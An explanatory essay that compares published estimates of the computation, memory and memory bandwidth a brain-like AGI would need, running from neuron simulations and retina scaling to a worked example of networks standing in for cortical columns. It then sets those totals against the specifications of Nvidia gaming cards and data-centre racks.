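The best-known evidence that individual neurons are complicated comes from David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, who simulated one large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex in detail. They fed it random spikes through its synapses, recorded its output, and trained artificial networks to predict that output to the millisecond. The network that worked well in their 2020 preprint had seven layers of 128 channels each, and they gave a range of five to eight layers in the version published in *Neuron* in 2021. The seven-layer network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the simulated neuron's voltage and also predicted its spikes very well.

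Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effect on a neuron depends on the voltage already there. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate the neuron.

Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network needs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, 20 million times Byrnes's limit. In the column example, a stand-in network with 100,000 parameters, updated 100 times a second, would use 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s. It would have to replace 10,000 neurons with a thousandth of the computing power that the seven-layer network used to imitate one.

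However, the experiment gives only an upper limit on the calculation needed to imitate the neuron, as the researchers acknowledged, because a smaller network might do as well. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2024), by Aaron Spieler and colleagues, later matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, roughly a thousandth as many. Its network has slowly fading internal memories, which suit a neuron much better than a general-purpose design does, so most of the apparent complexity had come from the choice of network. If the calculation shrinks in proportion, the figure for a whole brain drops to around 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is still above Carlsmith's range.

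Older results also suggest that simple models of neurons may be enough. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in the output of a detailed pyramidal-neuron model, compared with 82% for a single-layer network. Beniaguev's team set a different standard, requiring its network to predict individual spikes and the neuron's voltage with millisecond precision. Nobody knows which standard an AGI would have to meet. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the exact timing of spikes matters or only how many arrive in a given period.

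Carlsmith credits Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, with a structural argument that a neuron's branches can't add much computation. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one further operation that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. Now divide the inputs among ten branches, each of which does its own sum and its own 10-FLOP operation before the cell body combines the results. The total rises only to 1,120. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more branching points than inputs, so the total can't rise by more than a factor of about 11. This limit applies if the program already does some arithmetic for every input at every time step. But if the original estimate counts FLOP only for spikes, adding a hundred branches that need updating every millisecond could multiply it by 100.

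A neuron may do much less computation than the network needed to imitate it. Carlsmith notes that a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does, even though it takes a supercomputer to predict a hurricane. Beniaguev's team proposed testing neurons directly by trying to teach a living one a task that needs a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would seriously weaken the case for the low estimates, but Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

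The experiment is encouraging for someone building with columns because it shows that a trained network can replace a piece of simulated brain. An early version of the paper reported that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation it imitated. We don't yet know whether the speedup would be larger for a column, but the evidence on redundancy suggests it might be.

### Scaling up from the retina

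The functional method starts with a part of the nervous system whose job a computer can already do. Researchers measure how much calculation the computer needs for that job, then scale that figure up to the size of the whole brain, without modeling the inside of a neuron. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand it unusually well.

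The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which signals differences in brightness across space or time in one patch of the image. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the computation needed to match the retina from robot vision programs, which take about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. A million detections therefore take 100 million instructions, and repeating them ten times a second to keep pace with the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second.

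Moravec scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain in two ways. For *Mind Children*, his 1988 book, he scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13 operations per second, according to Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. For *Robot*, a decade later, he scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is about 100,000 times the size of a retina, which gave 10^14. (Carlsmith's survey of earlier estimates lists the higher figure under the 1988 book, but by Moravec's own account it came later.) An even earlier attempt, which compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits, had given 10^12.

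Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain introduces a lot of error. Moravec took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams, while Sarpeshkar estimated 0.4 grams, and this difference alone changes the answer by a factor of 20. Carlsmith tried scaling by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and got multipliers from a thousand to a million. Applied to Moravec's figure for the retina, these give 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain.

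The retina also does more than Moravec assumed. It adjusts to changing light, anticipates the path of moving objects and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Two neural networks published in 2017 and 2019 predict the spikes of retinal cells responding to natural scenes. They need roughly 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s for each fibre of the optic nerve, compared with the 1,000 Moravec allowed. Scaling these figures to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this estimate as weak evidence, partly because it depends on how efficiently a network covering all million fibres could share computation between them.

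The two kinds of retina estimate differ by a factor of at least 10,000 because their goals differ. The networks are meant to reproduce the retina's actual spikes, while Moravec wanted only the useful result, which is what a robot needs to find its way around. Albus's test for a column is closer to the networks' goal. Moravec's shortcut can be used for edge detection because the task is known, but we don't know the task for most of the cortex.

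Moravec's essay *Ripples and Puddles* explains that his estimate of 10^14 calculations per second assumes that "a few hundred thousand calculations per second" can do the job of a few hundred neurons. It adds that representing each neuron separately might take much more computation. His estimate therefore treats the brain as a set of units only slightly bigger than minicolumns, and allows about 1,000 calculations per neuron per second.

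One can make a similar estimate from the visual cortex, which does have columns. EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, takes about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second. Carlsmith had to guess how much of the visual cortex does this kind of sorting and how much more computing a network would need to do it as well as a person. His guesses give totals between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and he calls them "very made-up". In 2019, Eric Drexler compared networks for vision, speech and translation with the brain functions they resemble and argued that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for the whole brain.

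### Limits from energy and communication

A brain runs on about 20 watts. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. Carlsmith therefore calculates that an ideal computer with the brain's power supply could do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This is the limit method, and it gives the highest figure he takes seriously. He doesn't consider the limit certain, because the brain may not do anything that resembles FLOP, and in theory a computation can erase almost no bits.

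The brain is probably far from the limit. One spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Byrnes points out that much of a neuron's energy goes into carrying a spike along a nerve fibre, which moves a bit without computing anything. The limit is useful for showing that extreme estimates, such as the 10^43 for a molecular simulation, overstate the work a brain does.

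Carlsmith's fourth method, which he discusses only briefly, estimates the brain's computing speed from how fast information moves around it, using the speed that usually goes with that rate of communication. Christiano loosely compared the brain's capacity for communication with a V100's and found it similar or lower, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts instead used a standard test of how quickly a computer can follow links in a random network. It counted each spike at a synapse as one link followed, and estimated that the brain follows 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second. Eight leading supercomputers did 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link followed per second, and that ratio would put the brain between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

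That ratio describes how engineers balanced eight supercomputers, and evolution need not have produced the same balance. Since the two attempts give estimates that differ by a factor of at least 100, the communication method adds little to the other methods.

### The column example in numbers

The stand-in networks call for a simpler calculation:

FLOP/s = number of units × parameters per unit × 2 × updates per second

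A network normally uses each parameter once per update, in one multiplication and one addition, so each parameter takes two operations. A rate of 100 updates a second lies between the retina's 10 and the 200 that Albus assumed. At that rate, if a network with 100,000 parameters replaces each of the 1.6 million columns, the total is 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. If a network of that size replaces each minicolumn instead, there are 160 million networks and the total is 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

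The parameter count is only the forum participant's guess.

The formula only multiplies its inputs, so making any one of them ten times larger raises the total from 3.2 × 10^13 to 3.2 × 10^14. Some inputs could be wrong by more than others. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their starting values.

| Input | Starting value | Plausible range | Resulting FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
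| Parameters per unit | 100,000 | 10,000 to 60 million | 3.2 × 10^12 to 1.9 × 10^16 |
| Number of units | 1.6 million | 500,000 columns to 160 million minicolumns | 10^13 to 3.2 × 10^15 |
| Updates per second | 100 | 10 to 1,000 | 3.2 × 10^12 to 3.2 × 10^14 |
| FLOP per parameter per update | 2 | 0.2 to 20 | 3.2 × 10^12 to 3.2 × 10^14 |

The lower end of the last row applies if only a tenth of each network is active at a time, and the upper end if each network processes ten pieces of input at every update. The upper limit on parameters is one for every synapse in a column.

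The number of parameters matters most, and choosing between columns and minicolumns is largely another way of choosing that number. Giving each minicolumn 100,000 parameters takes exactly as much calculation as giving each column 10 million. Either way, the cortex has 16 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as in the less demanding version. A builder needs to know how many parameters the whole cortex requires, however they are divided.

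Two published guesses help check whether 100,000 parameters is reasonable. At Moravec's rate of 1,000 calculations per neuron per second, a column of 10,000 neurons needs 10^7 calculations a second. The stand-in network would use 2 × 10^7, which is very close. If the network stood in for a minicolumn instead, it would use 200 times as many calculations as Moravec's rate implies. In 2012, Ray Kurzweil divided the cortex into "pattern recognizers" and allowed each 3,000 calculations per cycle at 100 cycles a second. His total of 10^14 calculations a second implies roughly 300 million recognizers, about twice the number of minicolumns. At 2 FLOP per parameter, each recognizer would be a network of only 1,500 parameters.

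Neither Moravec's guess nor Kurzweil's confirms the example. Moravec's rate comes from the retina, which probably changes much less with experience than the cortex does, so the rate may include almost nothing for stored knowledge. Kurzweil's recognisers are as hypothetical as the stand-in networks. Letting the networks learn while they run would take comparatively little arithmetic, perhaps doubling the total to 6.4 × 10^13 for columns, as long as they don't need to be larger to learn well.

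The column idea looks less promising when the example is compared with the spike count. A stand-in network uses every parameter 100 times a second, which takes 200 FLOP/s per parameter. A synapse in the simplest version of Carlsmith's method needs only 0.1 to 1 FLOP/s, because it is idle most of the time. A stand-in network must therefore have 200 to 2,000 times fewer parameters than the tissue has synapses to avoid needing more arithmetic than the spike count. With 100,000 parameters for a column's 60 million synapses, the reduction is 600-fold, and the total of 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s is within the range of 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s that simple spike counting gives for the same number of synapses. With 100,000 parameters for each minicolumn, the reduction is only sixfold, and the stand-ins need more arithmetic than the neurons they replace.

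So at these sizes, column-level models save little or no computation compared with an ideal simulation of very simple neurons. They may have an advantage if real neurons are as complicated as Beniaguev's results suggest, because the simulation would then need far more computation and the column-level models might not. Column-level models also suit existing processors better than simulations of scattered spikes do.

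The main estimates are listed below. Some authors counted instructions or "calculations" instead of FLOP, which makes little difference at this level of precision.

| Method | Author and year | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Switching in brains and circuits | Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 |
| Retina, scaled by neurons | Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 |
| Retina, scaled by volume | Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 |
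| One supercomputer divided among columns | Albus, 2008 | 3 × 10^14 |
| Whole-brain copying, workshop range | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 to 10^25 |
| Synapses, including learning and firing | Sarpeshkar, 2010 | at least 6 × 10^16 |
| Pattern recognisers in the cortex | Kurzweil, 2012 | 10^14 |
| Comparison with AI systems | Drexler, 2019 | 10^15 |
| Mechanistic: spikes at synapses | Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^13 to 10^17 |
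| Functional: networks that predict retinal spikes | Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional: visual cortex | Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Physical limit | Carlsmith, 2020 | at most 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication: comparison with a V100 | Christiano, in Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^14 or less |
| Communication: links followed per second | AI Impacts, in Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
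| One deep network per neuron | Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up by Carlsmith, 2020 | 2 × 10^21 |
| Mechanistic, with lower inputs | Byrnes, 2023 | 10^14 or less |
| Worked example, one network per column | 100,000 parameters each | 3.2 × 10^13 |
| Worked example, one network per minicolumn | 100,000 parameters each | 3.2 × 10^15 |

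## Estimating memory and the speed of reading it

In the worked example, replacing each column with a network of 100,000 parameters takes 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than half the peak speed of one RTX 4090. The card would still be much too slow because it can't fetch the parameters from memory fast enough.

Unlike a synapse, a processor has to fetch each number from separate memory before using it. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) estimates that graphics processors of that year could do up to roughly 10^15 low-precision operations a second but read only about 10^12 bytes a second. Part of the processor therefore sits idle unless each byte is used in about 1,000 operations. Cannell adds that the ratio of operations to bytes was close to one to one for much of the history of ordinary processors.

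Engineers use a simple rule called the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models:

achievable FLOP/s = the lower of peak FLOP/s and (bytes read per second × FLOP per byte)

A stand-in network that stores each parameter in one byte does 2 FLOP for every byte it reads. An RTX 4090 reads 10^12 bytes a second, so it can do only 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s of this work, about 2% of its peak. Ordinary desktop processors can do roughly 20 FLOP for each byte they read, according to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), which is closer to the network's ratio. But they read only about 50 gigabytes (GB) a second, a twentieth of the card's rate.

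The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has been widening. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the speed of Nvidia's processors at high-precision arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Programs also don't always reach the advertised bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user at a time, and found that a small Nvidia L4 reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, but a much faster H100 reached only 27%.

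Brain simulations run into the same limit. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. Those nodes have a combined peak of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16, or about 1% of that. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) likewise attributes the limit at human scale to memory size, memory access and communication rather than calculation.

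### Counting synapses or counting knowledge

Estimates of the memory an AGI needs range from about 10 GB to more than 100 terabytes (TB, or thousands of GB). The high figures come from counting synapses. Cannell allowed one bit for each of 10^14 synapses, which comes to about 10 TB. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* starts from 10^15 synapses, each with a raw capacity of 5 to 10 bits, and divides the total by ten to allow for redundancy. That leaves about one bit per synapse, or roughly 100 TB. With Byrnes's preferred count of 10^14 synapses, the same method would give 10 TB.

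A simulation can need far more than one bit per synapse, because it must also record where each connection leads. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, nearly five bytes. The LineShine nodes that Feng and colleagues used have about 100 bytes of memory for every synapse in the model, though the simulation may not have used all of it. The team still compressed its index of connections and had the program regenerate synapses as needed instead of storing them. This works for connections that come from a repeatable random process, but not for those that hold something the brain has learned, which no random process would reproduce.

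In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimated how much an adult knows by starting from GPT-3, a language model whose 175 billion parameters take up 700 GB at four bytes each. He guessed that someone could compress it to 100 GB with little loss, and that it would still contain 100 times as much as any person knows about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip, insects and so on. One person's knowledge of such things would then take up about 1 GB. He thought that at least 10% of the cortex mainly stores this kind of knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB, or about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, he calculated that storing 100 bits a second for 25 years would also come to 10 GB, and said that this rate seemed too high if anything.

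Every number in that argument is a guess. One commenter objected that the argument is circular, because one of its premises is that a language model from 2022 already contains everything human-level language requires. Byrnes defended it by saying that AI models for recognising speech, analysing images and controlling robots do at least a decent job, and that he believes each would compress to less than 1 GB. He asked what all the information would be about if the brain really contains hundreds of gigabytes. His question is reasonable, although "decent" is a lower standard than human-level.

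Byrnes also had to explain why a brain would use 1,000 synapses to store one bit. In the visual cortex, each small patch probably has to learn to detect edges for itself, whereas a program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Elsewhere in the brain, a fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses, because the calculations happen at the synapses. A forum user called AI_WAIFU suggested that spare synapses also compensate for noisy and dying neurons.

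In June 2024 Byrnes raised the estimate after a reader reminded him of memory savants such as Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the English text of those books would take perhaps 3 GB when well compressed, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are much harder to compress. He concluded that his limit of 10 GB was shaky and that he was more comfortable with 100 GB.

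He thought the change made little difference to his forecast because he had already left room for error, but it uses up a lot of that room. An RTX 4090 has only 24 GB of memory, so 100 GB wouldn't fit on it, and a machine with the 4090's bandwidth could read 100 GB only ten times a second.

Human thought may not require reading all of memory, though. Byrnes imagines a man who looks at a painting and is reminded of nothing until a friend mentions a silly drawing she once made of him. If his brain had compared the painting with every memory, he would have made the connection without help. Byrnes infers that most of what a person knows is dormant at any moment, until some active thought leads to it. This is good evidence about conscious recall but weaker evidence about skills such as seeing or speaking, which may use a large store of knowledge continuously.

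### The spare room that learning needs

Byrnes had also confused how much information a system stores with how much it can store, a mistake the same update corrected. For example, a language model that starts with 10^11 random parameters and is trained on a single word has an enormous capacity but contains almost no useful information.

Spare capacity is important for learning. According to Byrnes, this is because a learner keeps track of a vast number of possible explanations for what it observes. Almost all of them are false, but the learner can't tell which until evidence accumulates. This would explain why AI researchers often find that training a large network and then compressing it works better than training a small one from the start.

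An AGI that stopped learning once it was built could do without the spare capacity, but Byrnes thinks a real AGI has to keep learning, so it would need at least some. He guesses, though, that fewer than 1% of the spikes at synapses involve these long-shot explanations, and that a small, compressed store of settled beliefs could handle the rest. If he is right, the AGI still needs the large store, but a builder could put it in slower, cheaper memory. The commenter who had accused him of assuming his conclusion disagreed, and considered capacity the more relevant figure. Nobody knows how much spare capacity human-level learning requires, so the 100 GB figure is better evidence of what an AGI must know than of how much memory it needs.

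### Cannell's objection and Byrnes's reply

Cannell accepted Byrnes's 10^14 spikes a second but estimated that a graphics processor would need 10^17 FLOP/s. His objection is mostly about the brain's sparse wiring. Graphics processors work best on full tables, but a table with an entry for every possible connection in the brain would be almost all zeros. *Cellular computation and cognition* puts such a table for the human cortex at 10^10 by 10^10, or 10^20 entries. With 10^14 synapses, only one entry in a million would represent a real connection.

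A sensible programmer would use many smaller tables for groups of densely connected neurons. Cannell assumed that about one entry in ten would then be a real connection, so 10^14 synapses would need 10^15 entries. Going through all of them 100 times a second takes 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousand times the spike count. The entries without a connection account for a factor of ten, and the other factor of 100 comes from processing every synapse 100 times a second when each receives only about one spike a second.

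Cannell also argued that if a program has to fetch about one byte for each operation, 10^14 operations a second require 10^14 bytes a second, the combined bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090 cards. On his assumptions, those cards could read fast enough but couldn't store the model, because they hold only 2.4 TB in total and 10^14 synapses take up 12.5 TB even at one bit each. In his own 2022 post, he expected early AGI to need 100 to 1,000 high-end graphics processors, mainly because of memory.

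Byrnes answered that the brain stores much less than 10^14 bytes. Cannell agreed that this was probably true, but argued that compressed information takes more work to use. For example, a neural network that stores a three-dimensional scene is very compact, but a program has to use all of its parameters to find out what is at a single point. A lookup table for the same scene takes much more space, but the program reads only a few entries. In Cannell's view, the brain is like the lookup table and a language model is like the compact network.

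Byrnes replied that if the brain used extra storage to save calculation, it ought to do more thinking per operation than GPT-3. He estimated that a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP. If the cortex does 10^14 FLOP/s, and a tenth of it spends 0.3 seconds on a thought about language, that thought takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP, ten times as much. Cannell instead estimated 8 × 10^11 FLOP for GPT-3 and between 3 × 10^11 and 3 × 10^12 FLOP for the brain, which he considered about equal. He thought the brain's real advantage was that it learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much data.

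Both calculations are too rough to settle a disagreement about a factor of ten, because they treat one pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to 0.3 seconds of human thought, which Byrnes himself called a vague analogy. But they make it hard to believe that compression multiplies the amount of computation by 1,000.

Another of Byrnes's guesses in the discussion is more useful to someone building with columns. He suggested that ten neighbouring synapses might act as one connection, and that the brain might repeat this group in each of ten neighbouring minicolumns, so it would use 100 synapses where a program needs one number. Leaving out these duplicates adds no calculation, so Cannell's point about compression wouldn't apply. His point about zeros doesn't apply to stand-in networks either, because they are full tables, but his point about bandwidth applies completely.

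### Two estimates from engineers

Forum estimates of the hardware needed vary widely. In a comment on Byrnes's post, a computer engineer who works on AI chips estimated that a brain would take 960 data-centre graphics processors. In another discussion, a computer engineer estimated 1.25 million. Both had in mind Nvidia processors from about the same period, and nearly all of the difference comes from their assumptions.

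| | 960 processors | 1.25 million processors |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in the brain | 6.8 × 10^13 | 8.6 × 10^13 |
| Bytes per connection | 1 | 29 |
| Total memory | 68 TB | 2,500 TB |
| What fixes the number of processors | Holding the data | Reading all of it 1,000 times a second |

For the lower estimate, the engineer first calculated how many processors the arithmetic would need. At 1,000 updates a second, 17 would be enough at their peak speed, but real programs fall short of the peak, so the engineer raised the number to 48. With 80 GB each, 48 processors hold only about a twentieth of 68 TB, so the engineer multiplied the number by 20.

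The higher estimate, 2,500 TB, comes from a magazine. Dividing it by the number of connections gives 29 bytes each, which the engineer thought plausible because each connection needs a strength, an address and temporary values for learning. Storing 2,500 TB would take about 31,000 processors with 80 GB of memory each. Reading it all 1,000 times a second would take 40 times as many, because each processor can read its own memory only about 25 times a second.

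The lower estimate used 1,000 updates a second for the arithmetic but didn't apply that rate to memory. Reading 68 TB 1,000 times a second would have taken 34,000 processors. The higher estimate probably overstates the speed needed, because it rests on the argument that a program must check every neuron's connections at every step, even when the neuron isn't going to fire. A simulator can instead wait until a spike arrives and then read only the synapses it reaches. At one spike per synapse per second, about 1,250 processors could read the 2,500 TB fast enough, but holding that much data would take 31,000, so capacity would again be the limit.

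### Memory for the column example

The calculation for stand-in networks has two steps:

memory = number of units × parameters per unit × bytes per parameter

bytes read per second = memory × updates per second

With one byte per parameter, 1.6 million columns of 100,000 parameters each need 160 GB. Reading every parameter 100 times a second takes 1.6 × 10^13 bytes per second. If each minicolumn has its own network of 100,000 parameters, the totals are 16 TB and 1.6 × 10^15 bytes per second. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve all four figures.

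These two versions come close to the figures on the two sides of the argument about memory. The column version needs slightly more than Byrnes's revised limit of 100 GB, and the minicolumn version slightly more than Cannell's 10 TB. Choosing between 100,000 parameters per column and 100,000 per minicolumn is therefore much the same as choosing whether to estimate memory by counting knowledge or by counting synapses.

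The speed of reading memory is the tightest limit in both versions. The column version would need less than half of one RTX 4090 for its arithmetic and seven cards to store its parameters, but it would need 16 to read them fast enough, even if every card reached its full bandwidth.

AI companies get around this limit by using each parameter many times per read. A chatbot, for example, can apply each parameter to many users' requests before fetching the next. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* estimates that a 1,000-to-1 imbalance calls for about 1,000 simultaneous users, and that someone running a large model alone might pay 1,000 times as much.

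The columns in one artificial brain can't share reads like this because each has its own parameters. At every step the machine has to fetch 1.6 million different networks and use each once. Even if all columns follow one algorithm, as Hawkins expects, they learn different things, so their parameters differ. Early vision is a partial exception, since the same edge detector may work everywhere in an image. But Byrnes puts the whole visual cortex at only about 18% of the cortex, so sharing one set of parameters across all of it would cut the total by less than a fifth.

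Processing several time steps at once doesn't work either, because a column's next input depends on what other columns are doing now. Cannell explains that a transformer can process a sequence of about 1,000 steps all together, but if the columns waited 1,000 steps before exchanging results, the delay at 100 steps a second would be ten seconds.

Running several copies of the same AGI would reduce the memory reading needed per copy, because one read could serve the same column in every copy. On a processor that can do 80 operations per byte, about 40 copies could share each read before arithmetic became the limit. But this works only while the copies have nearly the same parameters, which would diverge if each copy learned from its own experience.

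### If most columns are idle

If only a tenth of the columns needed updating at any step, the machine would read 1.6 × 10^12 bytes per second, but it would still have to store all 160 GB because any column might be needed next. The program would also need a quick way to tell which columns to skip without reading their parameters. Some language models already do something similar by dividing part of the network into "experts" and using only a few for each word. Ma and Patterson point out that such designs add to the demands on memory and communication.

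Feng and colleagues note that most neurons are silent at most steps of a simulation, so skipping silent steps could save reading. How much it saves depends on how many neurons are grouped together. At Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, a column of 10,000 neurons sends about 16 spikes in every hundredth of a second, so it is almost never silent. A minicolumn of 100 neurons sends a spike in only about one step out of six. Skipping silent steps would therefore save almost nothing in the column version but could save most of the reading in the minicolumn version, if a silent minicolumn isn't doing anything that will affect its later output.

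A builder could also move the arithmetic into the memory chips. Ma and Patterson estimate that this gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth for the same power. They don't recommend it for language models in data centres, because the programmer would have to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely interact. Stand-in networks are already separate pieces of 100 kilobytes each, so several hundred would fit in each section of memory. Whether the sections would rarely interact depends on how much data the columns have to exchange.

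### Traffic between columns

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates how many links the brain follows per second, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). It multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second to get 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. This estimate leaves out communication inside neurons. The standard computer test for TEPS uses a random network, which is probably harder to follow than the brain's wiring because more of the brain's connections are local.

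If every link carried one byte between units, the traffic would be 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 bytes per second. That is more than the column example needs to read all its parameters, and connections between chips are generally slower than memory.

Stand-in networks should need much less, partly because signals between neurons in the same column no longer count. A network with 100,000 parameters also can't accept much input. If its first layer has 100 units, each connected to every input, 1,000 inputs use up all the parameters. At one byte per input, all the columns together would receive at most 1.6 × 10^11 bytes per second, about 1% of what the machine reads from memory.

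This low figure holds only if 1,000 numbers can replace the signals arriving at a column's 60 million synapses. The finding that about ten variables can describe a local network's activity makes that plausible, but a column receives signals from many such networks. If it needs 100,000 inputs, a first layer of 100 units would have 10 million parameters, and the column version would need as much memory as the minicolumn version.

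Small messages can be slow to send even when they contain little data in total. Messages in Feng and colleagues' simulation averaged 357 bytes, but supercomputer links work best with several thousand bytes at a time. Sent one at a time, the messages would use only about 4% of a link's capacity. The team therefore bundled messages going the same way, and sent some early when the simulated nerve fibres would have delayed them anyway. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) also warns that links between chips can slow a simulation even when it has enough memory.

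Because the brain is slow, the delay on each message matters less than the number of messages. At 100 updates a second, each step lasts 10 milliseconds, and a message takes about a microsecond to cross one link in LineShine, so there is time for thousands of crossings in every step. Putting neighbouring columns on the same chip reduces the number of messages that must cross links, since most of a column's connections are short.

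## Comparing the totals with a PC and a server rack

The column version of the worked example needs 3.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, 160 GB of memory and 16 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The minicolumn version needs a hundred times as much of each. Makers' specifications aren't enough to tell whether either version fits in a PC or a rack, because the advertised speeds are often many times higher than a builder could use.

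### Converting the advertised speed

Nvidia's product page *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 3,352 "AI TOPS", or trillions of operations per second, for the company's best gaming card. That figure is for 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. It also assumes sparsity, meaning half the numbers in the network are zeros, arranged so the card can skip them.

Stand-in networks are full tables with 8 bits per parameter, so the card can't gain speed by skipping zeros. Its speed without skipping, which makers call the dense speed, is 1,676 trillion operations a second at 4 bits. Using 8 bits halves that to 838 trillion, and keeping a more precise running total of the products halves it again to 419 trillion, according to Nvidia's technical description of the card. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic runs at 105 trillion, about a thirtieth of the advertised speed.

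Comparing two machines by their advertised speeds can be just as misleading. The RTX 5090 looks 2.5 times as fast as the RTX 4090, which is listed at 1,321 trillion operations per second, but the 4090's figure is for 8-bit numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* puts the like-for-like gain at 27%. Advertised speeds can also understate the gain between racks. Nvidia lists 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 8 bits for its GB300 NVL72 rack, a figure that assumes sparsity, and 1.26 × 10^18 for the newer Vera Rubin NVL72, which doesn't. The newer rack therefore looks 1.75 times as fast, but it is 3.5 times as fast when neither figure assumes sparsity.

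A builder might manage with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia reports that existing AI models using its 4-bit format are often within about 1% of their accuracy with 8-bit numbers, but nobody has tried this on networks that replace columns. If it worked, it would halve the memory needed and the amount of data read from it, which matters much more here than the extra arithmetic speed.

### The machines

All the speeds below are dense. The 2011 card gains nothing from lower precision, so its entry is for 32-bit arithmetic.

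| Machine | FLOP/s at 16 bits | FLOP/s at 8 bits | Memory | Read per second | Power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC with a GTX 580, 2011 | 1.6 × 10^12 (32-bit) | no gain | 1.5 GB | 0.19 TB | 244 W | $499 (card) |
| PC with an RTX 4090, 2023 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 3.3 × 10^14 | 24 GB | 1.0 TB | 450 W | $1,599 (card) |
| PC with an RTX 5090, late 2026 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 4.2 × 10^14 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB | 575 W | $9,000 to $13,500 (whole PC) |
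| Server with eight Blackwell Ultra processors | 2 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^16 | 2.3 TB | 64 TB | 11 kW | not published |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 1.8 × 10^17 | 3.6 × 10^17 | 20 TB | 576 TB | 101 kW | not published |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 2.9 × 10^17 | 1.26 × 10^18 | 20.7 TB | 1,400 TB | 180 kW | not published |

The GTX 580's speed and memory come from *nVidia GeForce GTX 580* (2011), and its power and launch price from TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580 Rev. 2*. The figures in the server row are one ninth of those for a GB300 rack, which has 72 of the same processors.

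The power figures don't all cover the same equipment. The PC figures cover only the graphics card, while a complete RTX 5090 system needs about 1,000 watts. The server and GB300 rack figures cover only the graphics processors, at 1,400 watts each according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. The Vera Rubin figure is the rack's share of a whole data centre's power, including cooling and everything else on the site. Nvidia fits 40,000 Rubin processors into a 100-megawatt site, so 72 of them account for 180 kilowatts.

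Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported that Nvidia advertised 1,600 TB a second for the Vera Rubin rack at launch. Nvidia has since lowered the figure to 1,400.

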